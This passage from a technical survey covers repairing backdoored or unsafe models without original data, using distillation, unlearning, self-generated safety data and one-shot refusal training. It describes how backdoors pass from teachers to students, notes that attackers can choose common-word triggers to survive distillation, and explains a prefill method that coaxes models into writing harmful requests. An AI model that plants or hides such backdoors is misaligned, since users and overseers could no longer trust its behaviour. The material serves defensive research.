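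Training the generator requires gradients that pass through the teacher, and therefore access to the teacher's weights. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) uses no generator and needs only the teacher's logits, so it could also work for someone who can only query a model, provided the service returns logits.

### When the teacher has a backdoor

A student that matches its teacher on every possible input also reproduces the teacher's faults. Suppose the teacher has the backdoor from the earlier example and classifies any sign with a yellow square as a speed limit. The student starts without the backdoor, so it disagrees with the teacher on a stop sign with a yellow square. The generator's training rewards inputs that cause such disagreements. The generator may therefore learn to draw the yellow square, in which case the student learns the backdoor by training to match the teacher on those images.

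Hong, Zeng and colleagues made this argument in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023) and tested it on CIFAR-10 classifiers with ten kinds of backdoor. They tried three data-free methods. ZSKT is a version of the generator algorithm above, CMI adds losses that make the generated pictures more realistic, and the third method cuts all its training pictures out of a single large image. For comparison, they distilled each classifier on 10,000 real, clean pictures, and the backdoors mostly disappeared. With the data-free methods, between three and eight of the ten backdoors still worked in the student more than 90% of the time.

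The table gives accuracy on clean pictures and then the ASR, both in percent, for five of the ten triggers. The students in the last two columns learned from pictures generated by ZSKT, and the last column adds a defense called ABD.

| Trigger | Teacher | Real pictures | ZSKT | ZSKT with ABD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in a corner | 92.1 / 99.9 | 74.6 / 4.3 | 71.9 / 96.9 | 68.3 / 0.7 |
| Watermark | 93.8 / 100 | 77.5 / 11.1 | 82.7 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 22.5 |
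| 3-by-3 square | 93.4 / 98.7 | 72.9 / 1.7 | 80.9 / 96.8 | 71.7 / 33.3 |
| Blend | 93.9 / 99.7 | 78.0 / 4.3 | 77.0 / 74.4 | 71.5 / 23.1 |
| Faint wave over the whole picture | 90.5 / 97.3 | 77.4 / 0.0 | 77.9 / 0.0 | 72.2 / 0.0 |

A backdoor can also reach the student without a generator. The method that uses pieces of one image has no generator, and it passed on the watermark backdoor with an attack success rate of 100% even though none of the pieces contained the trigger. Hong and colleagues conclude that the teacher's probabilities on ordinary pictures can carry a backdoor. They suspect that the watermark resembles random patterns created when the method crops and distorts the image.

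It is hard to predict which backdoors will transfer to the student. The wave pattern never did, and the corner grid, which usually did, mostly failed to transfer (4.6%) when the teacher had 40 layers instead of 16. A repairer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the backdoor will transfer.

ABD tries to block both routes. It copies the teacher and shuffles the channels in the copy's last few layers. The shuffled copy usually misclassifies normal pictures, which depend on many channels, but it often still gives the attacker's class when a trigger is present, because a trigger depends on only a few. ABD penalizes the generator for pictures on which the original and shuffled teachers agree. Late in training, it also searches for one pattern that changes the student's outputs as much as possible and trains the student to ignore it, much like the min-max removal described earlier. When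 Hong and colleagues skipped their usual check of whether a shuffle works, shuffling alone left the watermark with an ASR of 57%. The pattern search alone left 44%, and both together left 22.5%.

The defense reduces accuracy, usually by a few points but sometimes by far more. On pieces of a single image, it lowered the watermark's ASR from 100% to 21.8% and the student's accuracy from 82.3% to 62.3%.

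An untrusted teacher may have problems other than a backdoor. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies teachers deliberately trained to perform poorly outside one kind of data. With such a teacher, the generator can drift toward images on which the teacher's answers are misleading.

### DHBE: distillation with a restriction

Yan and colleagues ran into the same problem. When they distilled backdoored classifiers with the plain generator algorithm, the backdoor worked in the student 50% of the time on average and up to 98% for some triggers. Their repair method, DHBE, therefore adds a second generator that produces possible triggers. The student minimizes

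$$L_S=\|T(x)-S(x)\|_1+\lambda\,\|S(x)-S(x+p)\|_1$$

where $x$ is a generated picture and $p$ is a small patch from the trigger generator, pasted at a random position. The first term makes the student copy the teacher. The second penalizes it for changing its answer when the patch appears, and the trigger generator learns to produce whichever patches change the answer most. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 in all the main experiments. The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so it has the backdoor at first and has to lose it.

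The second term should remove backdoors without affecting ordinary skills, because a trigger changes a picture much less than a real change of subject. Yan and colleagues measure the size of a change by adding up the changes to all pixel values. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels on a color picture changes the sum by at most 75. Turning typical cat pictures into typical dog pictures takes about 283, and cats and dogs are the two most similar classes in CIFAR-10. A classifier whose answer flips after a much smaller change is probably reacting to something other than the subject. The argument is weaker for tasks like face recognition, where the classes are closer together.

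Yan and colleagues used DHBE to repair nine backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, made with three attacks and three patch sizes. The average attack success rate fell from 87.3% to 1.6%, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.3%. Fine-tuning on 2,000 real images left an attack success rate of 14.3% and an accuracy of 90.6%. Another method reached an attack success rate of 0.3% with almost the same accuracy as DHBE, but it used 1,000 real images and knowledge of the attacker's target class. A DHBE repair took about six hours on one consumer graphics card.

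Pasting nine copies of the trigger into each picture can revive a backdoor that a repair has only weakened. This raised the average attack success rate from 2% to 61% in classifiers repaired by fine-tuning, but the rate stayed at about 1% in those repaired with DHBE.

DHBE did somewhat worse on harder data. On Mini-ImageNet, with a 5-by-5 patch, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 64.3%. On a dataset of 100 people's faces, a 3-by-3 patch still worked 6.5% of the time after the repair. All of these tests used patches, the only kind of trigger the generator can produce. DHBE could miss a trigger that warps the whole picture or blends in a second image.

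DHBE, from Yan and colleagues, keeps far more accuracy than ABD, from Hong and colleagues, but the two results are not directly comparable. DHBE repairs a copy of a large classifier, while ABD trains a smaller network from scratch, which loses accuracy even with real pictures.

### Distilling a language model on text or on probabilities

A repairer can distill a language model by training the student on answers the teacher writes, or by training it to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position. If the teacher gives "sorry" a 5% chance of coming next, a sampled answer will usually have another word there, but the probabilities always include the 5%.

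For backdoors, it makes a large difference whether the student is trained on the teacher's text or on its probabilities. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, which worked more than 98% of the time. They then distilled the teachers on 3,000 questions from the public Dolly dataset, or on sequences of numbers that the teachers wrote. None of this data demonstrated the backdoor. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.7% of triggered requests, slightly less than the 2.2% that undistilled models refused. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused 20.5% on average.

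The highest refusal rate, 85.5%, came from a trigger made of the common words "name", "difference" and "many". With the rare word "BadMagic", the same student refused 41.5% of triggered requests. An attacker who expects distillation can therefore choose common words as the trigger. Most of these results come from a single training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but training on the teacher's text transferred the backdoor less than training on its probabilities in nearly every comparison on the Dolly questions.

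The students also worded their refusals differently from the teacher. None of their answers contained the teacher's exact refusal sentence, even where a judge model counted 85.5% of the answers as refusals. A repairer who checked only for the attacker's wording would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

These results favor sampled text when the repairer suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. If no prompt contains the trigger, the teacher is unlikely to write the backdoor's output. Sampled text is much less effective at filtering out faults that affect a model's answers generally. In the same study, Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on a science benchmark, and the students also picked up what the teachers had learned through text. One student's score rose from 29.3% to 35.9% after it trained on answers to the unrelated Dolly questions. A model that has become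 too willing to help with harmful requests might similarly pass on that tendency through its ordinary answers.

### Self-distillation with a known trigger

Knowing the trigger makes the repair much simpler, because the faulty model can serve as its own reference model. A frozen copy of the model answers a prompt without the trigger, and the student learns to give the same answer when the trigger is added. A later section covers how to find the trigger.

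Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used this method on a newer kind of language model. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, predicts all the blanks at once, and fills them in over a number of steps. One of the backdoored models they studied wrote a command to delete files when a coding request contained the trigger. The student minimizes

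$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_j(x)\,\|\,p_j(x+t)\big)+\beta\sum_{j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_j(x)\,\|\,p_j(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a clean prompt, $x+t$ is the same prompt with the trigger inserted, and $q_j$ and $p_j$ are the frozen teacher's and the student's predictions for position $j$ of the answer. The first sum teaches the student to ignore the trigger. The second keeps its answers to clean prompts as they were, and the two have equal weight ($\beta=1$). Because the model predicts every position in one pass, nobody has to write or collect answers. An ordinary language model predicts one token at a time, so the teacher would first have to write an answer for the student to follow.

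Wang and colleagues repaired 40 backdoored models with 600 training steps each, using 512 prompts from the public instruction set Alpaca and changing only a LoRA add-on. The average ASR fell from 95% to 1%. A judge model rated the answers to clean prompts 3.57 out of 5 before the repair and 3.56 after it. The rating rose in some groups of models and fell in others, with the largest drop from 3.76 to 3.38. For 32 of the models, the attack also used Alpaca prompts, so the repair data resembled the backdoor's training data more closely than a repairer could normally expect. The other eight models came from a separate group of attackers, and their ASR after the repair was at most 5%.

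The method assumes that the model behaves well when the trigger is absent. This was nearly always true here, but one model, which had a backdoor for bypassing safety training, also complied with 18% of harmful prompts that had no trigger. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's ordinary behavior. Self-distillation treats such answers as correct and trains the model to keep giving them.

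If the model misbehaves without any trigger, an instruction can sometimes make it give better answers. *DUET* (2026) prompts the teacher to refuse questions on a topic and trains the student to refuse without that prompt. In a test with 500 questions about Harry Potter, telling a model that was only prompted to ignore earlier instructions undid much of the prompt's effect. The distilled model was less affected because its refusals no longer depended on an instruction that a user could override.

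### Choosing the student

DHBE and the repair by Wang and colleagues both train a copy of the faulty model. The copy already has that model's skills, so training is short and accuracy stays high, but it may also keep an unwanted ability that no longer appears in its answers.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small language model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English only. They trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. A student that started from random weights and learned from the same outputs took about as long as the oracle to learn Korean. The bilingual model's weights evidently still held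 some of its Korean, even though its outputs nearly matched the oracle's.

Someone repairing a model has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary unlearning methods instead. They first suppressed the unwanted ability in the trained model, then distilled that model into a student with random weights. The students again relearned the ability much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning. The result depends on how well the first step works. In an arithmetic test where the model was meant to forget multiplication and division, the best unlearning method left it with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on the forgotten operations. Another method left it with 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forgotten operations, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

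Training a student from random weights costs almost as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues offer a compromise called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs the damage by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. With $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=0$, a weight of 0.8 shrinks to 0.6. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning harder, but the repair takes more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much compute.

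Both versions need data because they distill on unlabeled pretraining text. A repairer would have to use public text instead, and would probably have less of it than the developer. When Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B to remove weapons-related knowledge, they distilled on text equal in size to 0.015% of the original corpus. Relearning became harder, but the score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by 4.88%. They attribute this drop to the small amount of text.

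### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Starting weights also matter because a student that shares them with its teacher can pick up the teacher's preferences from data that doesn't mention them. Suppose a teacher is told to love cats and writes thousands of number sequences. A filter removes anything that refers to cats, and a copy of the same base model trains on the rest. The student then names cats far more often when asked for its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduces it with two open-weight models.

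Cloud and colleagues explained it by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. In simplified form, let the shared weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's weights $\theta_0+\Delta$, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The student's outputs then differ from the teacher's by about $J\Delta$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on half the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and

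$$(\eta J^\top J\Delta)\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ \ge 0$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher's change $\Delta$, whatever the inputs are about. That change includes the love of cats along with everything else the teacher learned. If the student starts from different weights, the argument no longer applies, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with separate starting weights.

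Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later found some transfer between models with different starting weights. They trained students on numbers generated by teachers that preferred a certain animal, and counted a student as affected if its preference for that animal was stronger than every control student's. Among small Pythia models, 97% of the students were affected when teacher and student came from the same model, and the typical affected student became 35 percentage points more likely to name the animal. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% were affected, typically by less than one point, although one student gained 61 points.

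Different starting weights did not consistently prevent a student from picking up its teacher's preference for an animal when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. The students wrote the text themselves, and a filter removed passages that mentioned the animal, but the preference still transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In one test, a few hundred texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. Removing animal names from the probabilities greatly reduced the effect. Much of the preference had therefore passed through the teacher's probabilities for words that never appeared in the text.

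Tang and colleagues mostly studied small models and harmless preferences, and some of their strongest results came after so much training that the students' general language ability suffered. A safety fault in a large assistant may transfer more or less readily than these preferences did. How the student is trained probably matters less than the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) suggests, since Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the weights.

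Filtering might work better if it targeted the tokens responsible for the transfer. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), most of the transfer depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and leaving those positions out of training mostly prevents it. But finding them requires a second teacher without the fault, and a repairer who has one could distill from that model instead.

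These findings favor using a copy of the faulty model as the student when the repairer can state the fault precisely, as with a known trigger, and has a training term that acts on it directly. Copying preserves the most skill for the least computation. If the concern is a dangerous ability that someone might later restore by fine-tuning, a student with fresh or heavily damaged weights is safer, provided the repairer first suppresses the ability in the teacher. Fresh weights alone are not enough. In the poisoned-teacher experiments, the students were new, smaller networks, but they still picked up backdoors from their teacher.

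When a language model has an unknown fault, a reasonable choice would be to use it as a teacher and train a student from a different model family on text sampled from it. No one has tested that combination as a complete repair, and the student would still learn any fault visible in the teacher's text.

### Unlearning without the data

The relearning experiments used examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep. Some methods for classifiers are called zero-shot because they use neither, and start from just the weights and the name of a class.

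One such method searches for noise on which the classifier's loss for the class to forget is as high as possible. For each class to keep, it searches for noise with a very low loss, as plain inversion does. Fine-tuning on both kinds, with their class labels, teaches the classifier to associate the forgotten label with meaningless patterns, while the low-loss noise should preserve its performance on the other classes. On color photographs, the low-loss noise probably doesn't protect those classes well, because a student learned almost nothing from such noise in the distillation experiment described earlier.

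Gated knowledge transfer changes the distillation algorithm instead. A generator makes pictures and a new student learns the teacher's answers, but a gate discards any picture if the teacher's probability for the forgotten class exceeds a small limit. If the limit is 1% and the class is "cat", the gate discards a picture that the teacher calls 97% dog and 3% cat. The student learns the other classes and sees almost no evidence of what a cat looks like. It also misses many pictures that would teach it about the animals most similar to cats, so its accuracy on those classes is likely to fall the most.

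When the data to forget is available, *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* offers another method, ZS-PAG, which uses the altered pictures described earlier as stand-ins for the data to keep. ZS-PAG allows only weight changes that barely affect the layers' outputs for these stand-ins. If a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix $W$, a change $\Delta W$ has no effect on the output for that input when $\Delta W\,a=0$. For example, if every stand-in gives the layer the input (1, 0) or a multiple of it, only the second column of $W$ may change. This protects the model's behavior on the real data to keep only to the extent that the stand-ins produce the same activations as the real pictures.

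The method of Ahmed and colleagues also starts from the data to forget, but it estimates the curvature of the missing data and makes no pictures. Their update, introduced in the first section, is a single step of Newton's method. At the end of training, the gradients of all examples add up to zero, so the gradient of the remaining data must be $-\nabla_f$, the opposite of the gradient of the data to forget. Newton's method minimizes the loss on the remaining data by subtracting its gradient divided by its curvature, which gives

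$$w_{\text{new}}=w^*-H_r^{-1}(-\nabla_f)=w^*+H_r^{-1}\nabla_f$$

If a model has a single weight $w$ and its loss on each number $x$ is $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$, training it on 1, 2 and 6 gives their mean, $w^*=3$. To forget the 6, the repairer first computes its gradient, $3-6=-3$. Each number contributes a curvature of 1, so $H_r=2$ for the two that remain. Dividing the gradient by $H_r$ and adding the result to the weight gives $3-3/2=1.5$, the mean of 1 and 2, which is exactly what retraining on those two numbers would have produced.

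The repairer doesn't have the remaining numbers and must estimate $H_r$. With an estimate $\hat H$, the update leaves the remaining data with the gradient

$$(H_r\hat H^{-1}-I)\,\nabla_f$$

which is zero only if the estimate is exact. In the example, an estimate of 3 instead of 2 gives a weight of 2 and a leftover gradient of 1. This leftover can reveal something about the forgotten data, which is why the full method adds random noise to the weights. If the repairer can prove that the leftover is small, enough noise makes the result hard to tell apart from a model that never saw the data.

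Such a proof needs a loss with one minimum and positive curvature in every direction, which a linear classifier can have. A deep network has many minima and directions in which the loss is flat or curves downward, so $H_r$ may have no inverse and retraining has no single outcome to compare with. The Hessian's size is also a problem, since it has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries for a model with seven billion weights. A repairer could apply the method to a network's last layer and treat the earlier layers as fixed, but the guarantee would not cover anything those layers had learned from the deleted data.

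### From forgetting a class to removing an unsafe behavior

Researchers judge class unlearning by accuracy on the forgotten class and on the remaining classes. Accuracy on the forgotten class should fall to zero, because a model retrained without that class would never predict it, and accuracy on the other classes should stay the same. But if the data to be forgotten is one person's photographs, a retrained model would usually still classify most of them correctly, so zero accuracy would mean that the unlearning had gone too far.

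An unsafe behavior rarely has a class of its own. In the traffic-sign example, making the classifier forget "speed limit" would disable the backdoor, but would also stop it from recognizing real speed limit signs. It would instead need to forget stop signs with a yellow square, which the repairer can't produce without knowing the trigger.

Language models have no discrete classes to delete. The same knowledge of chemistry helps a model answer both a question about storing bleach safely and a request for a poison gas, but the model should refuse only the second. Removing that knowledge makes both answers worse. After unlearning, a model may also respond to a harmful request with nonsense or a confident mistake rather than a refusal, so the repairer still has to train it on what to write instead.

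## Safety training data that a language model writes for itself

Correcting a model that complies with harmful requests requires examples of such requests paired with the right answers. If the alignment data is unavailable, the model can write these examples itself, starting from its chat template.

### From everyday requests to harmful ones

In 2024, *Magpie* demonstrated this on a large scale. Two versions of Llama 3 wrote about four million requests and answers. Generating the smaller model's dataset took 206 GPU hours, and the larger model's took 614. A Llama 3 base model fine-tuned on the results did about as well on some tests as the official chat version, which Meta had trained on more than 10 million examples. Requests sampled this way tend to resemble the model's real training examples.

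A safety classifier found potentially harmful content in less than 1% of this data, so collecting 1,000 harmful requests would require generating more than 100,000 examples. GR-SAP, a method by Fang and colleagues, uses a false premise to elicit such requests directly.

### How GR-SAP produces its data

The prompt falsely tells the model that it has just refused a specific request because of concerns about some topic, such as theft, and asks it to repeat the request and explain the refusal. Fang and colleagues also write the first words of the model's answer, "Sure, the specific request is", followed by an opening quotation mark, so the most likely continuation is a request that the model would refuse. They sample 512 continuations for each of 38 topics, or 19,456 in total, and give each request back to the model as an ordinary message to collect its answer.

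GR-SAP uses three filters to remove poor requests. The first uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It drops the 5% of requests with the lowest perplexity, which are often trivial, and the 5% with the highest, which are often garbled. The other two filters then drop near-duplicates and requests that have little to do with their topic.

WildGuard, a public safety classifier, checks the remaining answers because even a model with intact safety training gives some unsafe ones. In an example cited by Fang and colleagues, Llama 3 generated a request for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel, then agreed to write it. GR-SAP keeps the requests that led to unsafe answers and replaces each answer by repeating the request with the added text "The above request is harmful. Please refuse it."

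The model under repair apparently writes the new answers itself. The paper doesn't name the model that writes them, but its discussion describes the model as correcting its own failures. WildGuard therefore identifies which answers are wrong, and the model writes the refusals. The model can easily refuse when explicitly told to, and fine-tuning then trains it to refuse without that instruction.

The safety examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data, or about 922 of 9,216 examples for the medical exam questions in MedQA. Half of the safety examples are rewritten answers if there are enough, which is far more than their share of what the model generates. Producing the safety data takes about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU, and the repairer can reuse the data for other tasks.

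### How closely the generated data matches the original

The first section mentioned how Fang and colleagues split the KL divergence between the original and the generated data into two terms. Written out, the first sum is the query shift and the second is the response error:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{generated})=\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{\hat q(x)}+\sum_x q(x)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(a(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\hat a(\cdot|x)\big)$$

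Here $q(x)$ is the share of request $x$ in the original data, and $\hat q(x)$ is its share in the generated data. For request $x$, $a(\cdot|x)$ is the distribution of answers in the original data, and $\hat a(\cdot|x)$ is the distribution of the model's answers.

Suppose half of the original requests are about weapons and half are about fraud, and the original answer is always a refusal. The model writes 80% of its requests about weapons and 20% about fraud. It refuses 95% of the weapons requests but only 60% of the fraud requests. The query shift is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. The response error is 0.5 ln(1/0.95) + 0.5 ln(1/0.6), or about 0.28, for a total of 0.50. Nearly all of the response error comes from fraud, although the model seldom writes about it, because the error is averaged over the original requests, half of which are about fraud. If the model never wrote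 about fraud, the query shift would be infinite.

The equation holds for any pair of datasets, so it can't show that the gap is small. Fang and colleagues call the query shift minimal based on MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. They could compute it only for OLMo 2, whose alignment data is public. Compared with that data, GR-SAP's requests scored 0.455 and its request-answer pairs scored 0.646. Three public safety datasets averaged 0.293 for requests and 0.244 for pairs.

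The generated data is clearly closer to the original than the public datasets are. But its MAUVE score of 0.455 is far below 1, so "minimal" understates the shift. MAUVE scores depend on a scaling setting, so the ranking of the datasets is more reliable than any single score.

The paper's assumption that the response error is negligible fits poorly with the need to rewrite bad answers. The decomposition also describes the data before rewriting, and the rewritten answers are meant to differ from what the model would have said.

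### Results, and public data that made models worse

The table shows the percentage of responses that were harmful, averaged over four sets of test prompts. Values in every column after the first are also averaged over five fine-tuning tasks. AEGIS and BeaverTails are public safety datasets, which Fang and colleagues mixed in at the same 10% proportion.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | AEGIS | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
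|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | 3.73 | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.39 | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 37.25 | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

Fine-tuning with BeaverTails left three of the four models far less safe than fine-tuning with no safety data. For Llama 3, the rate of harmful answers was five times as high. Fang and colleagues had already removed every answer labeled unsafe, and they suspect that low-quality or noisy examples caused the problem. Some of the remaining answers may also have been harmless without being refusals, which could train a model to engage with harmful requests. AEGIS worked about as well as GR-SAP on Mistral but more than doubled the rate for OLMo 2. Anyone repairing a model with a downloaded safety dataset should therefore first test its effect on that model.

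OLMo 2's rate was 0.60% after fine-tuning with its real alignment data, slightly worse than the 0.50% with GR-SAP. This is the only direct comparison with the data that GR-SAP replaces. However, OLMo 2 had the least room for improvement of the models tested, because fine-tuning without any safety data raised its rate to only 0.95%.

GR-SAP lowered Mistral's harmful-response rate after fine-tuning on MedQA from 41% to 13.1%. Accuracy on the medical questions also fell, from 56.9% to 52.7%, though it varied considerably between runs. For most other combinations of model and task, accuracy fell by less than one point.

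### Most of the gain came from rewriting

Fang and colleagues also tested the steps of the method separately. On Llama 3, training on unfiltered, unrevised data gave a harmful-response rate of 5.91%, compared with 6.28% without safety data. The filters made almost no difference, with rates between 5.72% and 6.24%. Dropping the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 4.99%, and rewriting them lowered it to 0.58%.

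Uncorrected data that the model wrote itself was nearly useless for Llama 3. The improvement depended on WildGuard, which found the bad answers. Sampling may also have helped, since rewritten refusals make up as much as half of the final safety data. For OLMo 2, every version of the data gave a rate between 0.50% and 0.57%.

Fang and colleagues also used WildGuard to evaluate the final models. If WildGuard misses some kind of harmful answer, answers of that kind stay in GR-SAP's training data and count as safe in the evaluation. They compared WildGuard with a second classifier, Llama Guard 3, but only on the models before fine-tuning. Both classifiers ranked the models in the same order, but WildGuard classified 37.3% of answers from Mistral, the worst model, as unsafe, while Llama Guard classified 23.6% as unsafe. Anyone who repairs a model using data built with one classifier should check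 the result with a different one.

Raising the share of safety data from 10% to 30% increased Llama 3's harmful-response rate on one test set, WildJailbreak. The rate rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, and from 0.62% to 4.54% after fine-tuning on harder mathematics. Fang and colleagues suggest that so much generated text adds noise. Another possible explanation is that the filters left too few rewritten refusals, since a 30% share of the mathematics data is about 2,150 examples and half of those should be rewritten refusals.

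Their theory doesn't predict this. It gives an upper bound on the safety lost in fine-tuning, and one term of the bound is proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda=r/(1-r)$ and $r$ is the share of safety data. Raising $r$ from 10% to 30% lowers $1/\lambda$ from 9 to about 2.3. An upper bound can fall while the actual loss rises, so the experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, but the theorem doesn't help in choosing $r$.

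### Refusing harmless requests

Fang and colleagues did not test whether their models had begun to refuse harmless requests. The harmful-response rate cannot reveal this problem, since a model that refuses everything has a rate of zero. Their own example of a murder scene is a reason for concern, because a novelist may well request one.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured this drawback for a similar mix. They fine-tuned Mistral and Llama 3 on three tasks in a row, adding the same 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples. The safety examples came from a public collection and consisted of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers.

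On Mistral, training on these written answers lowered the harmful-response rate to 51.1 points below the original model's. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous by 53.4 points. Scores on the three tasks stayed about the same, so a company that checked only its own task would not have noticed the increase in refusals.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried distillation on the same 500 examples, training the model to match the original model's logits instead of the written answers. The harmful-response rate ended 5.4 points below the original model's, and refusals of harmless requests rose by only 5.1 points. This method suits cases where a good earlier version of the model is available to match. In GR-SAP's experiments, Mistral gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the test prompts before any fine-tuning, and training a model to match it would preserve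 most of those answers.

Better-chosen harmless examples may reduce refusals of harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studies features of harmful requests that a model learns to associate with refusing. These refusal triggers are unrelated to backdoor triggers. The model is likely to refuse a harmless request that shares such a feature. Adding 248 harmless examples that matched these features balanced safety and helpfulness better than adding about 22,000 general ones from the Alpaca dataset. The method needs only the harmful requests to find the features, so a repairer could presumably apply it to requests that the model has generated.

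### Recovery from a single example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired damaged models with one safety example. The example is a question about how to bypass system security checks, followed by a short refusal that tells the user to follow security guidelines. They trained each damaged model on this example ten times, which took a minute or two of GPU time.

The next table shows the harmful-response rate in percent. In the last three columns, the first number is the rate after fine-tuning damaged the model's safety, and the second is the rate after the repair. The fine-tuning used 100 harmful examples, ordinary database queries, or data with a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests.

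| Model | Before damage | Harmful examples | Database queries | Backdoor, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 1.5 | 95.5 / 0.0 | 18.5 / 0.0 | 92.7 / 0.0 |
| Mistral | 23.6 | 98.5 / 16.4 | 34.5 / 17.0 | 82.4 / 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.1 | 98.8 / 10.0 | 27.0 / 9.7 | 92.7 / 10.6 |

Accuracy on the database task changed by at most 0.2 points. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, and training on ten reduced GPT-4.1's rate of unsafe answers from 12.4% to zero after the same kind of damage. The repair mostly returns a model to its earlier level or slightly below it, so Mistral, which was not very safe before the damage, still gave unsafe answers to about one prompt in six.

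Finding the example took more resources than using it. Zhang and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, had Llama 2 write the refusals, and searched for the example $w$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{harm}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta(w)}\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{task}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta(w)}\big)$$

plus a term that stabilizes the search. Here $\theta_0$ is the original safe model, $\theta^*$ the damaged one, and $\theta(w)$ the damaged model after training on $w$. The chosen example should make the model answer harmful prompts as it did originally and task prompts as it does now. This search requires the original model, harmful prompts and task data, but a repairer can simply reuse the published example.

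The choice of example matters. Three general refusals each lowered a damaged Llama 2's rate from 95.2% to 0.3% or less. A refusal about one subject sometimes worked less well, leaving the rate at 12.4% for hate speech and 16.4% for malware.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the gradient that a refusal produces. They decompose it into directions in weight space and find that the 20 strongest account for 86% to 95% of its squared size, depending on the model. That alone is weak evidence, because the gradient of a weight matrix for any short text has at most as many independent directions as the text has tokens. Stronger evidence is that the main directions for a single general refusal overlapped heavily with those for the whole set of refusals, scoring between 0.75 and 0.94 out of 1. Different refusals apparently push the weights in much the same direction, so training on one can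 replace training on many.

Too strong a correction can make the model refuse harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they applied the correction directly to the weights at more than 1.2 times the normal strength. At normal strength, they measured skills such as mathematics and summarization, but none of their seven test sets was designed to detect refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

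### A learned prefix

Another way to fix unsafe behavior is to leave the model's weights unchanged and add something to its input. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) found that a written instruction such as "Generate safe responses" helps only partly. They instead put 50 learned vectors, which don't have to correspond to actual words, before the embeddings of every prompt.

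For Llama 2 7B, the prefix has about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size. The file is 4.71 MB, compared with 13 GB for the model, so a vendor could send it to customers like a software patch.

Training requires prompts and a safer reference model, which the repairer only has to query. The prefix starts as the embeddings of a written safety instruction. In the first stage, training adjusts it so that the faulty model gives the reference model's answers. The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the reference model's answer $y_w$ with the faulty model's own answer $y_l$:

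$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_P(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_P(y_l|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

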